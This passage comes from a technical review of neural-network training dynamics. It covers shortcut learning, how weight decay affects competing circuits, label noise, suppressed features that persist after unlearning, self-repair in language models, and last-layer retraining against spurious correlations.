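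Chou and Hoang trained small transformers on 16,384 sequences for 15,000 epochs and varied the share of sequences on which the shortcut worked. Their adversarial test contained 2,048 new sequences on which the shortcut fails. A network that follows the shortcut scores 0% on this test, one that guesses scores about 50%, and one that has learned the rule scores 100%. They counted a network as generalising if it reached 100% at any check during training. The table gives the number of successful seeds out of 30.

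| Shortcut agrees with label | One layer, one head | One layer, two heads | Two layers, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 16 | 23 |

A stronger shortcut made the two-layer networks much more likely to learn the rule and the one-layer, one-head networks less likely to. At 90% agreement, both kinds first followed the shortcut, with near-perfect accuracy on agreeing sequences and close to zero on exceptions. Nearly all the one-layer networks kept following the shortcut. Many of the two-layer networks improved on the exceptions after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs, while remaining accurate on the agreeing sequences.

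The benefit for two-layer networks also appeared with a different shortcut, whether the first number was odd or even. With two heads, the number of successful seeds rose from 0 to 20 to 23 as agreement increased. In another version, the network had to give the remainder when the sum was divided by 3, and the shortcut was the first number's remainder, which carries no information at 33% agreement. No two-layer network succeeded at that level, but with two heads, 28 of 30 succeeded at 15% agreement and 27 at 50%. Agreement below chance therefore helped as much as agreement above it.

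The benefit of a second layer is less general. When the task was the remainder of the sum and the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number, one-layer, one-head networks succeeded in 15 of 30 runs at 50% agreement, more than any two-layer network at any agreement level. Hermann and colleagues also found that deeper networks relied more on shortcuts. In their data, though, a network could extract the core feature as directly as the shortcut, so the rule did not require extra layers. Adding five numbers is harder, and a second layer may help.

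### Saturation and conflicting gradients

Chou and Hoang attribute their main result to shortcut saturation, the state in which the agreeing examples have almost no loss left and so produce almost no gradient. The network still gets the exceptions wrong, so they keep producing large gradients. They argue that at 90% agreement, the gradient from exceptions should be at least nine times as large as that from agreeing examples. A network with enough capacity can then reorganise itself around the rule. With balanced data, the shortcut never saturates, so neither group of examples dominates.

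To test this, they computed the average gradient for each group of examples and compared the two gradients' sizes and directions. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

| Network and agreement | Size ratio, exceptions to agreeing examples | Cosine similarity | Successful seeds out of 30 |
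|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head, 70% | 2.4 | −0.95 | 2 |
| One layer, one head, 90% | 8.8 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Two layers, two heads, 50% | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Two layers, two heads, 70% | 2.6 | −0.50 | 13 |
| Two layers, two heads, 90% | 16.8 | −0.08 | 23 |

The 9-to-1 ratio is weaker evidence for this explanation than it may seem, because a network stuck on the shortcut should show it too. In the simple model above, the shortcut stops changing at 90% agreement when the error is 0.9 on an exception and 0.1 on an agreeing example. There are nine times as many agreeing examples, so the two groups' gradients cancel. Apart from the effect of weight decay, any network that has settled on the shortcut should show opposed gradients in the ratio r/(1 − r). That is 9 at 90% agreement and 2.3 at 70%, close to what Chou and Hoang measured in the one-layer networks that were stuck. The ratio therefore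 can't by itself explain how other networks escape.

The higher ratio of 16.8 is also hard to interpret. It comes from the end of training, when most of those networks had reached 100% on the adversarial test, so it largely compares two small remaining errors. It also varied widely between seeds.

At 70% and 90% agreement, networks that generalised had less conflict between their gradients than those that did not. Among two-layer, two-head networks at 90%, the final cosine similarity averaged 0.10 for those that generalised and −0.65 for those that did not. This difference may be a result of generalising, since a network that answers both groups correctly no longer has to trade one off against the other. Resolving the conflict is also not enough for a network to learn the rule. With balanced data, the gradients stopped opposing each other in 28 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs, yet none of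 these networks learned the rule. They may have memorised their training data instead.

Another measurement suggests a different explanation. Chou and Hoang scored how closely an attention head's output reflects whether a number is odd or even, with a maximum possible score of 0.867. In two-layer, two-head networks at 90% agreement, the score was already 0.80 when the shortcut was at its strongest, while the corresponding score with balanced data was 0.29. To learn the shortcut, a network has to learn which numbers are odd, which it also needs to work out whether a sum is odd. The shortcut may therefore have supplied part of the rule, much as BERT's word-matching heads support its handling of swapped sentences.

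This would also explain why a shortcut that is wrong unusually often is just as helpful, since the network still has to read the number's remainder to use it. All the shortcuts in these experiments were the remainder of one of the numbers in the sum, so the results can't separate the two explanations. Testing a shortcut unrelated to the numbers, such as an extra symbol that agrees with the label 90% of the time, could separate them. If saturation is what matters, this shortcut should help as much as the remainders did.

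So far, the evidence for any explanation of the switch is correlational. Chou and Hoang ran ablations in the version where the shortcut was the first number. Removing attention raised adversarial accuracy by 42 percentage points in trapped one-layer networks and lowered it by 28 points in two-layer networks that generalised. This shows what attention did in those networks, but not why training changed its role. Testing the saturation account directly would require changing the size of the exceptions' gradients during training and seeing whether the outcome changed.

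Some networks also lost the rule after learning it. The results above used a weight decay of 0.1. With a weight decay of 0.4 and 90% agreement, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached 100% on the adversarial test, but 15 of them then went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut. This would fit the efficiency theory if the shortcut needs smaller weights than the rule, but Chou and Hoang did not measure the efficiency of either.

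### Two stable outcomes

Some one-layer networks stay on the shortcut and some two-layer networks leave it late, which suggests that training can settle on more than one solution. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models this with a theory of how strategies spread through a population when individuals copy successful ones.

The players are the training examples. Each pushes the weights in a direction that mainly trains either a core subnetwork, which computes the intended rule, or a shortcut subnetwork. Its payoff is the fall in its own loss after the update. Payoffs depend on how much training each subnetwork has already received and on γ, which measures how strongly a strategy affects the other subnetwork. Suppose that γ is 0.5, the shortcut subnetwork has received 0.4 units of training and the core subnetwork none. The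 formulas of Li and colleagues then give these payoffs:

| Example's strategy | Update trains the core | Update trains the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Shortcut | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If every example follows the core strategy, each receives 1.2 and would receive only 0.3 by switching. If every example follows the shortcut strategy, each receives 0.6 and would receive −0.6 by switching. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. All examples do better in the all-core equilibrium, but the core strategy has the higher payoff only when more than about 57% of examples follow it.

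In the model, each example's influence is proportional to its error, so exceptions gain influence as the shortcut improves. At 90% agreement, exceptions account for 10% of the total error at the start and half of it when the shortcut stops growing. If only the exceptions follow the core strategy, that share is still below 57%, and the network stays on the shortcut.

Li and colleagues prove that random variation then determines the long-run outcome. If every update uses the full training set, the population ends up in the all-shortcut equilibrium. If updates use small random batches and the training set is large enough, it ends up in the all-core equilibrium. Roughly, this is because a few core examples in the same batch can receive the high payoff together, even when they are rare in the full training set.

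They tested this on images of coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. The examples' gradients grouped mainly by colour after full-batch training and mainly by digit after training with batches of 128, which agrees with the theory. The test accuracies, 97.1% and 98.1%, add little because the test images had the same mix of colours as the training set.

The proofs assume that separate core and shortcut subnetworks already exist. Li and colleagues found some support for this in one small network, where three neurons in the last hidden layer encoded the digit and a fourth encoded the colour. In larger image networks, the shortcut may be harder to isolate. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some blocks of layers on data with a shortcut and others on data without it, and found that no single block accounted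 for the loss of accuracy. Early layers mostly encoded the shortcut, while later layers mostly lost features needed for the intended rule. We would expect gradient starvation to cause the loss in later layers, but the experiment did not test this.

### Should training data be balanced?

A common remedy for shortcuts is to balance the training data, for example by discarding examples where the shortcut and the rule agree until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The simple model supports this, since the gradient on the rule is largest at 50% agreement. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that training can fail badly when exceptions are extremely rare. Li and colleagues recommend giving more weight to examples that train the core subnetwork.

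Chou and Hoang found that balancing can remove a shortcut without making the rule easier to learn. At 50% agreement, their two-layer, two-head networks neither relied on the shortcut nor learned to add. In an easier version of the task, with numbers from 0 to 10, all ten such networks learned the rule at every level of agreement, including 50%. Balancing therefore seems risky mainly when a network can't learn the rule from balanced data. For networks too small to abandon the shortcut once they had learned it, balancing was the better choice even on the harder task.

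Chou and Hoang did not test any balancing method. They used the same number of examples at every level of agreement, whereas balancing a training set by discarding examples also shrinks it. Balancing their 90% set this way would leave only about 3,300 of the 16,384 sequences. Their experiments also didn't go above 90% agreement, so the results don't show that more extreme imbalance would help.

Researchers can also weaken a shortcut without changing the mix of examples. Hermann and colleagues made one less available by shrinking image backgrounds. *Gradient Starvation* introduces spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the logits. The penalty keeps the network from becoming very confident from one feature alone, so some error remains to train the others.

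Spectral decoupling was tested on coloured digits, with the usual colours mostly reversed in the test set. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%. The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour, but with less confidence, so the digit's shape usually decided the answer. The researchers chose the training settings partly using the test data, so the 68.4% is somewhat optimistic. On photographs in which hair colour was linked to gender, a version of the method raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 40% to 83%. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%, so choosing by average accuracy would have favoured the network that relied more on the shortcut.

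## Does training remove the losing circuit?

The image networks trained with spectral decoupling relied mainly on a digit's shape but still used its colour, so a losing circuit can remain in the network. Weight decay can shrink it, but the loss itself penalizes it only on training examples where it gives the wrong answer. Training on other tasks can also overwrite the circuit if those tasks use the same weights.

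A memorising circuit usually answers every training example correctly. In the 113-answer model, the right answer always becomes more probable when either circuit adds more to its logit, so gradient descent without weight decay keeps strengthening both circuits. The generalising circuit may outgrow the memorising one, but the memorising circuit never shrinks. In this model, only weight decay can remove it.

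### The cheapest mixture of two circuits

How much of the memoriser weight decay leaves behind follows from a short calculation in the model of Varma and colleagues. Let w_G and w_M be the logits that the generaliser and the memoriser add to the right answer in training, and let P_G and P_M be the parameter norms they need to add a logit of 1. Multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^k, so k measures how steeply output grows with weight size. To add a logit of w, a circuit needs weights w^(1/k) times as large as for a logit of 1. The squared norm of the two circuits together is therefore

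P_G² w_G^(2/k) + P_M² w_M^(2/k)

The cross-entropy depends only on the sum w_G + w_M, so we can hold that sum fixed and look for the split with the smallest squared norm. For k below 2, moving a tiny amount of logit from one circuit to the other makes no difference at the best split. This gives

P_G² w_G^(2/k − 1) = P_M² w_M^(2/k − 1)

and therefore

w_M / w_G = (P_G / P_M)^(2k/(2 − k))

The result agrees with the theorem of Varma and colleagues, in which each circuit's strength is proportional to P^(−2k/(2 − k)) when k is below 2. If the memoriser needs twice the norm of the generaliser, the best mixtures are:

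| k | Memoriser's logit relative to generaliser's | Memoriser's share of total logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 1.2 | 1/8 | 1/9 |
| 1.5 | 1/64 | 1/65 |
| 1.8 | 1/262,144 | Less than 0.001% |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 |

At k = 1, the first small contribution from an inefficient circuit adds almost nothing to the penalty, so it is worth keeping. At k = 2, each unit from the memoriser adds four times as much to the penalty as one from the generaliser, so the best mixture contains no memoriser.

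Stronger weight decay weakens both circuits but does not change their shares, just as it did not move the ungrokking transition. The kind of penalty does affect the shares. The theorem also covers penalties on other powers of the weights, and with a penalty on their absolute values, the best solution drops the less efficient circuit even at k = 1.

For a network of ReLU layers without biases, k is the number of layers, so the model predicts that weight decay favours complete removal in any such network with at least two layers. This prediction may not hold in real networks, where biases, normalisation and skip connections change how the output scales with the weights. The semi-grokking runs suggest that two circuits can stay balanced for millions of epochs. The theorem also assumes that the circuits use separate weights.

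### A leftover that accuracy misses

Even a memoriser with a fifth of the logit leaves held-out accuracy perfect. Suppose the total logit is 10. On a new pair, the generaliser adds 8 to the right answer, the memoriser adds 2 to a wrong one, and the other 111 answers stay at 0. The right answer has a probability of

e^8 / (e^8 + e^2 + 111) ≈ 0.962

The correct answer leads by 6 units of logit on every new pair. The loss is about 0.039 on new pairs and 0.005 on training pairs, but little of this gap comes from the memoriser interfering on new pairs. Deleting the memoriser would raise the probability of the correct answer only from about 0.962 to 0.964. Most of the gap exists because the generaliser alone supplies 8 units of logit to the correct answer on new pairs, whereas the two circuits together supply 10 on training pairs.

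Accuracy would fall only if the memoriser contributed more than the generaliser, which at the best mixture requires the memoriser to be the more efficient circuit. At k = 1, five leftover memorisers that each need twice the generaliser's norm would together contribute more than the generaliser, but accuracy would stay perfect as long as they gave different wrong answers. The calculation assumes that a memoriser is as confident on new pairs as on training pairs. A less confident one would be even harder to notice.

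### When weight decay protects the worse circuit

The theorem describes the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. When k is above 2, a circuit needs the most squared norm per unit of logit when it first starts to contribute, so weight decay can keep an unused circuit from growing even if it is the better one. The table shows the squared norm for k = 4, with P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and a total logit of 10.

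| Generaliser's logit | Memoriser's logit | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 12.90 |
| 0.59 | 9.41 | 13.04 |
| 2.2 | 7.8 | 12.65 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.18 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Using only the generaliser gives by far the lowest penalty. But if a network starts with only the memoriser, the penalty rises as the generaliser grows, until the generaliser supplies a seventeenth of the logit. Below that threshold, gradient descent shrinks the generaliser back to zero. The threshold is 1/65 at k = 3 and 1/9 at k = 6. At k = 2 there is no threshold, and the generaliser can grow from any start above zero.

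The trap remains even when the total logit can change. For a very small circuit with k = 4, the loss gradient on its weights scales with the cube of their size, while weight decay scales linearly. Weight decay is therefore stronger than the gradient, however inefficient the established circuit is.

Deep linear networks provide a close parallel. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, found that weight decay can create a bad minimum at zero weights in networks with more than one hidden layer, but not in networks with one. One hidden layer means two layers of weights, or k = 2, so the boundary is the same.

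Random variation between small batches can move some networks off a solution they have settled on. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, studied deep linear networks that can settle on solutions of different rank, meaning the number of independent patterns they combine. They proved that if the weight penalty and learning rate are small enough, small-batch training can always jump from a higher rank to a lower one but never back. Noise can therefore remove a surplus pattern, which would help a network move from a memorising solution that uses many patterns to a simpler general one. It would not help if the general solution needed a pattern that the network lacked. However, Ersoy and Wiesner saw noise add a missing feature to three-layer linear networks, so the one-way result may depend on its limits on the penalty and learning rate.

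A result from Doshi and colleagues also fits the model. With very strong weight decay, some of their networks learned modular addition and then lost it, as all their weights collapsed towards zero. This happened only with neurons whose output grows faster than linearly with their input, such as neurons that square it. A two-layer network has k = 3 with squaring neurons and k = 2 with ReLUs. The collapse also required an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, so k alone cannot explain it.

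Many multi-layer networks do grok, so the trap can't be universal. Their random starting weights may already put the generaliser above the threshold, or the two circuits may share weights that the memoriser keeps large.

### Coexistence under label noise

The calculation so far assumes that both circuits answer every training example correctly. If some training answers are wrong, the rule fails on those examples, and memorising them lowers the loss. Doshi and colleagues found that networks trained without regularisation learned addition and also reproduced the wrong answers.

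With suitable weight decay, their networks first fitted all the training data and generalised. Training accuracy then dropped suddenly from 100% to roughly the share of correct labels (65% when 35% of the labels were corrupted). The networks now gave the true sums on the corrupted examples, even though this increased the training loss. Weight decay had removed the memorised answers because the reduction in loss they provided no longer outweighed the penalty on the weights needed to store them.

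Different forms of regularisation led networks to ignore the wrong labels in different ways. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, converted memorising neurons into generalising ones, as weight decay did. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activity of each neuron, left the memorising neurons in place but gave their signals less weight. The networks with batch normalisation also trained on small batches, which has a regularising effect of its own. Still, a network can ignore the wrong labels while keeping the neurons that stored them.

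With more noise, the rule can become the leftover circuit. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer ReLU networks on half of a table for arithmetic modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. Even at 80%, the rule is still the best single predictor of a pair's label, because the correct label is 28 times as likely as any particular wrong one (20% versus about 0.7%).

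At this level of noise, the networks did poorly on held-out pairs, but they had learned the rule internally. Liu and Lu showed this by rewriting each neuron's weights as a sum of waves, then keeping only the strongest frequency in its output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. The filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on held-out pairs. A network built from the discarded waves still fitted much of the noise but did poorly on held-out pairs.

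In a second test, which did not require choosing frequencies, Liu and Lu replaced the ReLU function in trained networks with a squaring function or a reversed ReLU. Held-out accuracy stayed the same or improved, while the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong labels. Unlike the rule, the memorized wrong labels apparently depended on the exact shape of the ReLU.

Dividing the neurons into two groups improved held-out accuracy, especially when there was little noise, but by far less than filtering frequencies. Liu and Lu ranked neurons by how wave-like their weights were, or by the largest contribution each could make to the output, and used a separate set of correct examples to decide how many of the top neurons to keep. Filtering the selected neurons also worked less well than filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have contained part of the rule.

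Doshi and colleagues could separate the rule from the noise by removing neurons, but their main test used 35% noise, squaring neurons and squared error. Liu and Lu used ReLU neurons, cross-entropy and often much more noise. Any of these differences might explain why the same neurons held both the rule and the noise in Liu and Lu's networks. The frequency filter works only when researchers know the mathematical form of the rule. Because ReLU neurons are not linear, the outputs of the two filtered networks also do not add up to the original output.

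### Tasks that need both rules and facts

Sometimes a network should keep its memorised answers. English speakers can form "jumped" by a rule but have to memorise "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) turned this into a task they could solve mathematically, in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Each input is a long list of random numbers. The rule, which sets the label for most inputs, is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. A share ε of the inputs are "facts", with labels chosen at random. The training data are the same as in a task with label noise, but the learner must also recall the random labels.

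A simple linear classifier cannot do both well. Farné and colleagues then analysed kernel regression, which behaves like an extremely wide network with fixed random features and a trainable output layer. In their theory, only two properties of the features matter. μ₁ measures the linear part, which can express the rule, and μ⋆ measures the nonlinear part, which can store separate facts. With squared error, the weight penalty that gives the best performance on the rule is

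λ = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

or zero if this is negative. If 10% of the examples are facts, the expression in brackets is about 0.94. Features with μ⋆² = 0.94 μ₁² need no penalty, so the learner recalls every fact and still applies the rule as well as any kernel of this kind can. For ReLU features, μ⋆² is only about 0.36 μ₁². They need a positive penalty to learn the rule as well as possible, and that penalty erases some of the facts. If μ⋆² is larger than 0.94 μ₁², the learner keeps all the facts but applies the rule less accurately.

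In the formula, increasing μ⋆² reduces the best penalty by the same amount. Giving the facts their own part of the representation therefore protects the rule much as weight decay does, without erasing the facts. With hinge loss, another common training loss, the two goals nearly coincide.

Trained networks can also reach this favourable state. Farné and colleagues trained image networks without weight decay on 6,144 photographs. The labels for cats and dogs followed a rule, while the 1,228 photographs of cars had random labels. They then froze all but the output layer and refitted that layer with different penalties. With the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs, a four-layer network still retained the label of every car. A two-layer network lost some of the car labels, and one with random features lost many.

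This was probably easier than separating a rule from noisy sums. All the facts were pictures of cars, so the network could recognise them as a separate group before recalling their labels, whereas a sum with a wrong label looks like any other sum. The experiment does not show that depth alone made the difference.

### Hidden or deleted

Training can also penalise a circuit's output directly, for example when developers want a model to forget something. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) tested what remains after such training in a network small enough to trace completely. Its encoder compresses 16 features into four numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the features from them. In the main experiments, two of the features, A and B, use opposite directions along the same line. After ordinary training, they penalised the network for reconstructing B.

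They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an input containing B gets a higher score for B than an input without it, with ties counting as half. When they kept the encoder fixed, the penalty lowered AUROC to 0.505, where chance is 0.5. They then restored one number, the constant added to B's output before the ReLU, to its value before suppression, and AUROC rose to 0.815. In a matched group of 30 networks, the same change gave 0.820, compared with 0.853 before suppression. Training had mostly pushed the scores below zero, where the ReLU set them to zero.

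Recovery was incomplete. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 35.5% of inputs containing B. Taking the absolute value of the hidden score made the output much larger but gave an AUROC of 0.159, because the network then responded more strongly to A than to B. A larger output is therefore not enough to show that a suppressed ability has returned.

A fixed encoder cannot lose B, so the harder test was to train the encoder too. When the encoder had the same learning rate as the decoder, the size of B's contribution to the four hidden numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the constant then gave an AUROC of 0.501, no better than chance.

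To find out which part of training had weakened B, Samanta and colleagues continued training the networks in which B had been suppressed with a fixed encoder, in three different ways. They measured what remained of B with a linear probe, a separate classifier trained to detect B from the network's hidden activations.

| Further training | Size of B's contribution | AUROC of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
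| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| Only B's output | 0.1756 | 0.882 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| The other 15 outputs, without B in the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 |

Training on B's own output, including the penalty, silenced that output but barely weakened B's signal in the hidden layer. Training on the other outputs nearly erased the signal, because it disturbed their reconstruction and the encoder could reduce the resulting errors by shrinking it. Training used no weight decay, so interference between tasks was enough to cause this.

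In the last row, B never appeared in the inputs, so it disturbed nothing and its contribution stayed exactly the same size. The probe still did worse because other parts of the encoder had changed. In a larger network, a losing circuit that stays inactive on the training data might avoid interference in the same way. An active circuit can also avoid it if the other tasks don't read the directions it uses. Of the three pressures, only weight decay acts steadily on an idle circuit, because it shrinks weights whether or not they are active.

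Even interference left traces of B. A more flexible probe based on decision trees still detected it with an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding noise equal to 10% of the usual size of the hidden signal reduced the AUROC to 0.506, so the remaining information was fragile.

The architecture also affects what suppression does. With an extra trainable layer between encoder and output, restoring the constant gave an AUROC of only 0.538. With GELU neurons, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the output for B shrank to about a twentieth of its former size, but AUROC stayed at 0.851, so the network was still detecting B. The experiments used artificial features in tiny networks, and restoring the constant required a saved value from earlier in training. They show what can survive suppression, but not how much usually survives in a language model.

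### What takes over after an ablation

Researchers often ablate a circuit to find out whether it still matters, but removing one part of a network can change what the other parts do. McGrath and colleagues described this in language models in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. It is now usually called self-repair.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name, and the logit for "Mary" normally exceeds the logit for "John" by 2.57. Removing all three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

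Backups are hard to find in an intact model. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part by its activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. They therefore measured the effect of removing each head with and without the main heads present, and looked for heads whose effect grew when the main heads were absent. This method ranked known backups above other heads 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads.

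The compensating parts may already be active in the intact model rather than dormant. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that they oppose the main signal there, and that an ablation releases this opposition. The researchers tested four language models on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually changed the signal in these neurons from its normal value to the value for the opposite verdict, and measured how much other parts of the model contributed.

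As the main signal weakens, the response of a backup that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat and then rise, while that of a part that always opposes the signal should change linearly. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses at three signal strengths and used them to predict the responses at two strengths in between. The typical error was 9% of the response range. Of 81 parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded clearly to the signal, 52 of them by opposing it. One neuron in Gemma lowered the score for the correct verdict by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 when the main signal was fully reversed.

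The same pattern held for seven of the ten heads the researchers could test in GPT-2 small's name task, so at least some apparent backups there normally push the other way. The other three may work by a different mechanism. The researchers chose the 81 parts for promoting or suppressing words related to truth, so the proportion that opposed the signal may not hold for a whole model.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of a model's repair comes from opposing components suppressing less. In GPT-2 XL, they removed ten heads that retrieve the right name, and the rest of the model made up for 0.97 units of the lost logit. Heads known to suppress the predicted name accounted for 0.32 units by suppressing it less. All other heads and neuron layers together added 0.51, and the remainder came from the model's final normalisation step. The 0.51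 is a net change across many components, so it could still include opposing parts of the kind that Ahmad and colleagues found.

Repair also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, and interpolated their results to the same direct loss of 0.5 units. The model with 410 million weights made up for the whole loss, while the one with 12 billion was left with a loss of about 0.38. Much of the difference came from suppression. In the intact models, the suppressing heads lowered the logit by about 1.1 units in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the small model had more suppression to release.

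Researchers therefore need to disable the winning circuit and test what the remaining parts can do to find out whether the losing circuit is still there. Doshi and colleagues removed the generalising neurons and found that the network still reproduced the wrong sums. The language-model experiments do not show that the compensating heads once lost a competition. Gupta and colleagues followed four Pythia models through training and found that suppression broadly rose and fell with the models' tendency to favour the right name too strongly in their middle layers. The compensating heads may have developed to correct this excess. To identify a backup as a former rival, researchers would need to follow it through training and find a time when it controlled the answer.

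## Do leftover circuits change behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

A network can contain a leftover circuit that has no noticeable effect on ordinary inputs. To find out whether it affects unfamiliar ones, researchers need evidence from within a single network, because a network that relies on one mechanism for some inputs and another for others must contain both. If networks from two training runs respond differently to a new input, different circuits may have won in the two runs, and neither network has to contain a leftover.

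### Different winners in different runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on the inference task MNLI. Every run started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out examples, and pairs of models agreed on the label for 93.1% of these examples on average.

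The models differed far more on HANS, which tests whether they rely on word overlap. The table shows their percentage accuracy on four kinds of sentence where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Sentence type | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| With a relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
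| Passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The seed made a large difference on the first three types but almost none on passives, where the shortcut won in every run. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so small differences between runs determine which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this. The models that did relatively well on word-overlap sentences and those that failed badly lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

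Different strategies won in different runs, but McCoy and colleagues tested only the models' answers, so their results don't show whether a BERT that followed the shortcut also contained a weaker circuit for grammar. The subnetworks that Bhaskar and colleagues found inside a single BERT are more direct evidence on this question.

Memorising networks differ between seeds in a less systematic way. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on photographs from ten classes, using the same random labels but different starting weights for each network. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they became more confident as training continued but disagreed more with one another. Across different starting weights, a new image was equally likely to get any of the ten labels. Networks trained on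 the true labels disagreed little on either set of images.

This suggests that a memorising circuit can give confident answers to unfamiliar inputs, so a leftover memoriser could in principle override a weak rule. It also suggests that comparing seeds could show which kind of leftover circuit is causing an error, since errors from memorising should change with the seed, while errors from a shortcut should recur, as they did on passives. Attri and Guth could not test this because the networks trained on random labels had no rule to learn.

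### How a weaker circuit can decide the answer

When two mechanisms in a network add their logits, the input can determine which one prevails. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found something close to this in networks trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in 95% of the training images the background matches the bird. The logits for a whole image were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone.

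Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clear view of water raises the logit for "waterbird" by 4 relative to "landbird", while a waterbird in the image raises it by 1.5 and a landbird lowers it by 1.5. The background circuit is then dominant, and the bird circuit is the leftover.

| Image | Background circuit | Bird circuit | Total | Answer | Answer without the bird circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
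| Waterbird on water | +4 | +1.5 | +5.5 | Waterbird (99.6%) | Waterbird |
| Landbird on water | +4 | −1.5 | +2.5 | Waterbird (92%) | Waterbird |
| Landbird on water in fog | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Landbird (62%) | Waterbird |
| Landbird on plain grey | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | Landbird (82%) | Tie |

The bird circuit never changes the answer in clear weather, but it determines the answer in fog because the background circuit weakens. The bird circuit's own output is the same in both conditions.

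In this example the leftover circuit corrects an error, but it could also cause one. If the network relied mainly on the bird and the background circuit was the leftover, the background circuit could determine the output when the bird was blurred. The network would then make mistakes that tests on clear images had not revealed.

The last column of the table shows what would count as proof. Researchers have to change the leftover circuit inside a trained network and show that this changes the error rate on off-distribution inputs. The same change should have little effect on ordinary inputs, where the other circuit determines the output. A similar change to unrelated parts of the network should have a smaller effect on off-distribution errors. Showing that a hidden layer contains information about the bird is not enough, because the network may not use it. Changing the input isn't enough either,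 because that doesn't identify the part responsible. The seed comparisons don't meet this standard, because they didn't change the inside of any network.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues first tested networks on birds with and without backgrounds. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird type and background type. A network trained on Waterbirds scored 73.8% on images with backgrounds and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. When the training set contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds, the scores were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey did little better on the grey images, at 95.5%. The networks could therefore recognise the birds well, but backgrounds often led them to the wrong answer.

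The researchers then discarded the last layer, kept all the other weights fixed and fitted a new last layer to a small set of images in which the background did not predict the bird. They did the same for three other tasks. On CelebA, the network had to recognise blond hair, and gender was the shortcut because only 1% of the training photographs showed blond men. On MNLI, the shortcut was words such as "no" and "never", which often appear in contradictions. On CivilComments, the network had to recognise toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims were the shortcut.

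| Task | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

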